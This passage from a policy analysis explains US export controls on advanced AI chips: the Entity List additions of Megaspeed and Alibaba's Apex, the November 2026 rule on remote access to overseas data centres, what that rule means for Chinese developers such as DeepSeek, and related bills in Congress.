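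The departments did not announce any charges. According to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and told the Associated Press that Alice Huang had left in August 2025. Singapore is investigating whether anyone made false declarations about servers that went through the country to Malaysia. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use the country to get around them.

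When BIS listed Megaspeed, Nvidia had already been refusing to sell to it for 17 months, so the listing could do little about new chips bought directly from Nvidia. But Nvidia's refusal covered only its own sales, while an Entity List entry also applies to resellers, server makers and suppliers of spare parts and software.

### Apex and Alibaba's reply

Alibaba called the addition of Apex "erroneous" and promised to use every legal avenue to challenge it. In *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, Liang (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". BIS listed Apex because of a risk, so this claim, even if true, would not fully rebut the listing.

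Public evidence shows that Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance that June. Megaspeed offered shares in Speedmatrix, one of the Malaysian subsidiaries, as collateral. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting.

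A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit on computing power Alibaba wanted to rent. This is plausible, because companies that rent out AI chips often wait for a guaranteed customer before buying the hardware. If the payment was a deposit, Alibaba helped finance Megaspeed's purchases, but that would not show that the chips ever went to China. Bloomberg said it was unclear which findings had led Commerce to list Apex.

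Bloomberg also said this might be the first time the US had put an Alibaba company on the Entity List. The practical effect on Alibaba is probably small, because the entry covers only Apex and suppliers can still deal with Alibaba's other subsidiaries.

Apex complicates the idea that Commerce avoids listing Chinese companies. Its ultimate parent is Alibaba, one of China's best-known businesses, but Apex is listed under Singapore, and Bot Mutiny notes that the rule does not name a parent company. Officials could restrict part of Alibaba's supply of computing power without publishing an entry under China.

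### Why BIS did not list Megaspeed sooner

A week before Megaspeed's listing, Commerce faced heavy criticism for not acting. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, though by the time of the listing he was returning to the post. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. The Treasury can take part in the End-User Review Committee's decisions, so Bessent may have known more about the delay than other critics did.

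Trump was asked about the disagreement on 16 November. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press article, he suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," Trump said, adding that he understood both sides.

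This is the closest the public record comes to official confirmation of the motive that Reuters reported in June. It also helps explain why, in Reuters' account, additions had stopped for other countries as well as China. If Commerce worried about Beijing's reaction to the listing of a company in Singapore, its caution went well beyond entries under China. That still would not explain a pause in listing Turkish suppliers to Iran.

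Trump's remark is limited evidence because he was guessing at Lutnick's reasons, was talking about Megaspeed, and did not mention DeepSeek or any vote by the committee.

The New York Times gave a different explanation, reporting that Commerce had halted its own investigation in 2025 and passed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators, citing a senior Commerce official's approval. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) identifies the official as Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Commerce officials denied that the official had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered. If the newspaper was right, pressure from Nvidia may have mattered as well as relations with China.

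In their joint statement, the two departments said the transfer was the normal next step after the inspection and that other reports were inaccurate. They did not explain why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. The government may hold off on listing a company to avoid alerting it to a criminal investigation, but Megaspeed had known of the government's interest since agents interviewed its chief executive in June 2025.

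BIS listed the company six days after the statement. The listing also came after the planned date of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen, so officials may have waited until after the meeting, but the domestic criticism explains the timing at least as well.

China's first steps after the listing showed little sign of anger. On 24 November, the day after the listing took effect, China extended its suspension of some controls on dual-use exports to the US. Beijing had probably prepared that decision earlier, but could have held it back in protest. However, China's reaction to the listing of six Megaspeed companies and one little-known Alibaba subsidiary is a poor guide to how it would react to a listing of DeepSeek.

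### Rented chips under the old rules

American export controls were designed for things that cross borders, such as chips, software and technical drawings. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that selling computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre abroad could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that no one could have shipped to China without a licence.

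Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world (CM Trade Law, 2026), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that the requirement still applied. A Chinese developer could therefore rent Blackwells from a Malaysian company, but could not buy them for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

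Megaspeed's business was also renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, so some of what critics found most objectionable may have been lawful when it happened. The investigation concerns the more serious possibility that chips physically left the data centres where they were supposed to be.

### Who needs a licence now

The interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

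Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. But the scandal more likely sped up the rule than inspired it. Before the announcement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as long expected and said it could help Commerce answer its critics.

The rule adds two licence requirements for advanced chips and the servers that contain them. Under one, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips or servers to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is based, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new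 restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the affected data centres as those in embargoed countries.

Under the other requirement, suppliers now need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries that Lutnick judged to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. No licence is needed if the recipient has its headquarters in the US and the supplier files reports.

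BIS measures "significant" computing power in total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million TPP. In January 2026 BIS set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP for chips it would consider licensing for China case by case, according to Compute Law Blog. About 571 chips at that ceiling would reach the limit.

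Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how BIS tried to prevent the easiest forms of evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading chips across several buildings. An operator that imports chips for a local bank may also need a licence if it later gives a Chinese company access to them. The rule still covers an American chip inside a foreign-made server, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

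The rule exempts some uses, so Chinese companies can still rent chips for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network. This could matter far more to Alibaba than to a company that mainly develops language models.

### A Chinese developer renting chips in Malaysia

Suppose an AI developer in Beijing wants to train a model on 1,000 advanced chips for three months. It finds a Malaysian company with a data centre in Johor. Each chip has a TPP of 20,000, so the total is 20 million.

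In October 2026 the Malaysian company could buy the chips from an American supplier without a licence, because it was not Chinese and BIS was not enforcing any general licence requirement for Malaysia. The developer could then use the chips remotely from Beijing. No chip would enter China, and under BIS's old opinions the rental was not an export. The supplier would have had a legal problem only if it knew of something else, such as a plan to use the model in weapons development.

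A month later the same supplier needs a licence, both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company. The supplier must also find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the developer uses a company in Singapore to conceal its ownership, the supplier is expected to look for the ultimate parent.

Changing the details changes the result:

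| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Malaysian company imports 1,000 chips for the developer to rent | Usually no licence needed | Licence needed because of the destination and the customer |
| A Japanese company imports 1,000 chips for the developer to rent | Usually no licence needed | Licence needed because of the customer |
| A Japanese company imports 400 chips for the developer to rent | Usually no licence needed | Usually no licence needed, since the total is 8 million TPP |
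| A Japanese company imports 400 chips for each of two linked data centres | Usually no licence needed | Licence needed, since the total is 16 million TPP |
| An American cloud company imports 1,000 chips for its data centre in Malaysia and rents them to the developer | Usually no licence needed | Licence needed because of the customer, though not because of the destination |
| The developer's own Malaysian subsidiary imports 1,000 chips | Licence needed | Licence needed |

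If the chips are already in Johor and the developer has been using them since September, the Malaysian company has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a business that has to buy new chips every few years, but the developer still has three months to finish training.

The 400 chips in Japan show that a developer could get around the limit by renting from several unconnected companies and keeping each rental below it. This would be slow and expensive for training one large model, which needs its chips close together, but much less of a problem for smaller experiments or for answering users' questions.

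### The consequences for DeepSeek

DeepSeek's largest training runs would be well above the limit. Will DePue estimates that the larger version of V4 needed at least 2,000 Blackwells. Even at 21,000 TPP each, which understates their power, those chips would total 42 million TPP, three and a half times the limit.

How much the rule hurts DeepSeek depends on where it gets its chips, which is still unknown. If it rented Blackwells abroad for V4, it can no longer count on doing the same for its next model. If it used smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia, as a US official claimed, a rule about foreign data centres changes little. The rule could also make smuggling more attractive by removing a lawful alternative.

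The rule also makes the legality of earlier rentals less certain. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS used the new rule to make "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that had already served such customers. A supplier that relied on the old opinions would have a reasonable defence, but might have to argue it.

In the rule's first days, unnamed people reportedly predicted delays at Moonshot and Zhipu. But BIS may still grant licences, and Chinese developers may find more computing power in China.

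### Compared with listing DeepSeek

For large amounts of rented computing power, the new rule does much of what an Entity List entry for DeepSeek would have done, and in some ways more. BIS can apply it without evidence against DeepSeek, and DeepSeek cannot avoid it by setting up a subsidiary, because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent is located. The rule also treats DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu alike, so one developer cannot rent chips for another.

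The rule is also easier to defend to Beijing in one respect, because it does not accuse any particular company of helping the army or breaking the law. But it affects far more Chinese companies than listing DeepSeek would. The administration announced it on the day Trump left for Asia to see Xi, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of avoiding every restriction on China's access to American technology. It may matter that the Treasury and the National Security Council wanted the rule, and that BIS made a point of telling the public it was theirs.

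In November, other parts of the government had BIS issue a 132-page rule. They could presumably have had it publish an entry for DeepSeek too if they had wanted one as much, even though the head of BIS may be able to hold up a listing by not publishing it.

The rule leaves out nearly everything else a listing would cover, such as network switches and commercial software. DeepSeek can also rent computing power below the limit, and the rule does not prevent it from distilling American models.

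Listing DeepSeek could also affect its access to computing power inside China. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the way for licensed sales of some advanced chips to China in January 2026, it required buyers to prevent remote access by "prohibited part 744 parties". Part 744 contains the Entity List, so that phrase presumably includes companies on it. If a Chinese cloud company receives Nvidia's H200s under such a licence, it may be able to rent them to DeepSeek while DeepSeek is unlisted. Once BIS listed DeepSeek, the cloud company would probably have to turn it away. BIS also required applicants to name their remote users in China, so officials should at least learn about such an arrangement.

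For most of the other companies in Reuters' report, neither November measure is a substitute for a listing. CXMT needs equipment and parts for its factories, not rented AI chips, and the Chinese suppliers of parts for Russian drones need ordinary electronics. The seven companies that BIS listed have no reported connection to either business.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress was already trying to close the rental gap. In 2025, Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it has not become law.

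The bill would go further than the rule by letting BIS control access to chips directly. Under the rule, BIS still controls shipments and transfers of chips, and reaches rentals indirectly through what a supplier knows about the data centre. Under the bill, it could require a licence for a rental even if no one was supplying new hardware. This would give BIS a stronger legal basis for regulating operators that already have all the chips they need.

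In the Senate, according to the Associated Press, other bills would:

- let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China;
- ask Commerce to track chips so that they do not end up in unauthorised places;
- press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

In early December Congress was also considering adding stricter chip controls to its annual defence bill, and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before going ahead, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Using the defence bill is attractive because Congress passes one every year, while a separate chip bill can wait indefinitely for a vote.

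Tracking would help most with the problem BIS cited in the Megaspeed listing, because a licence condition is of little use if a server can be moved out of Johor unnoticed. Congressional review would matter more to DeepSeek, which might otherwise get a licence to buy H200s.

A law would also be harder to trade away than a rule. BIS could suspend the remote-access rule, as it did the Affiliates Rule, if China offered enough in return. Trump could not suspend a requirement in the defence bill unless Congress had given him the power to waive it.
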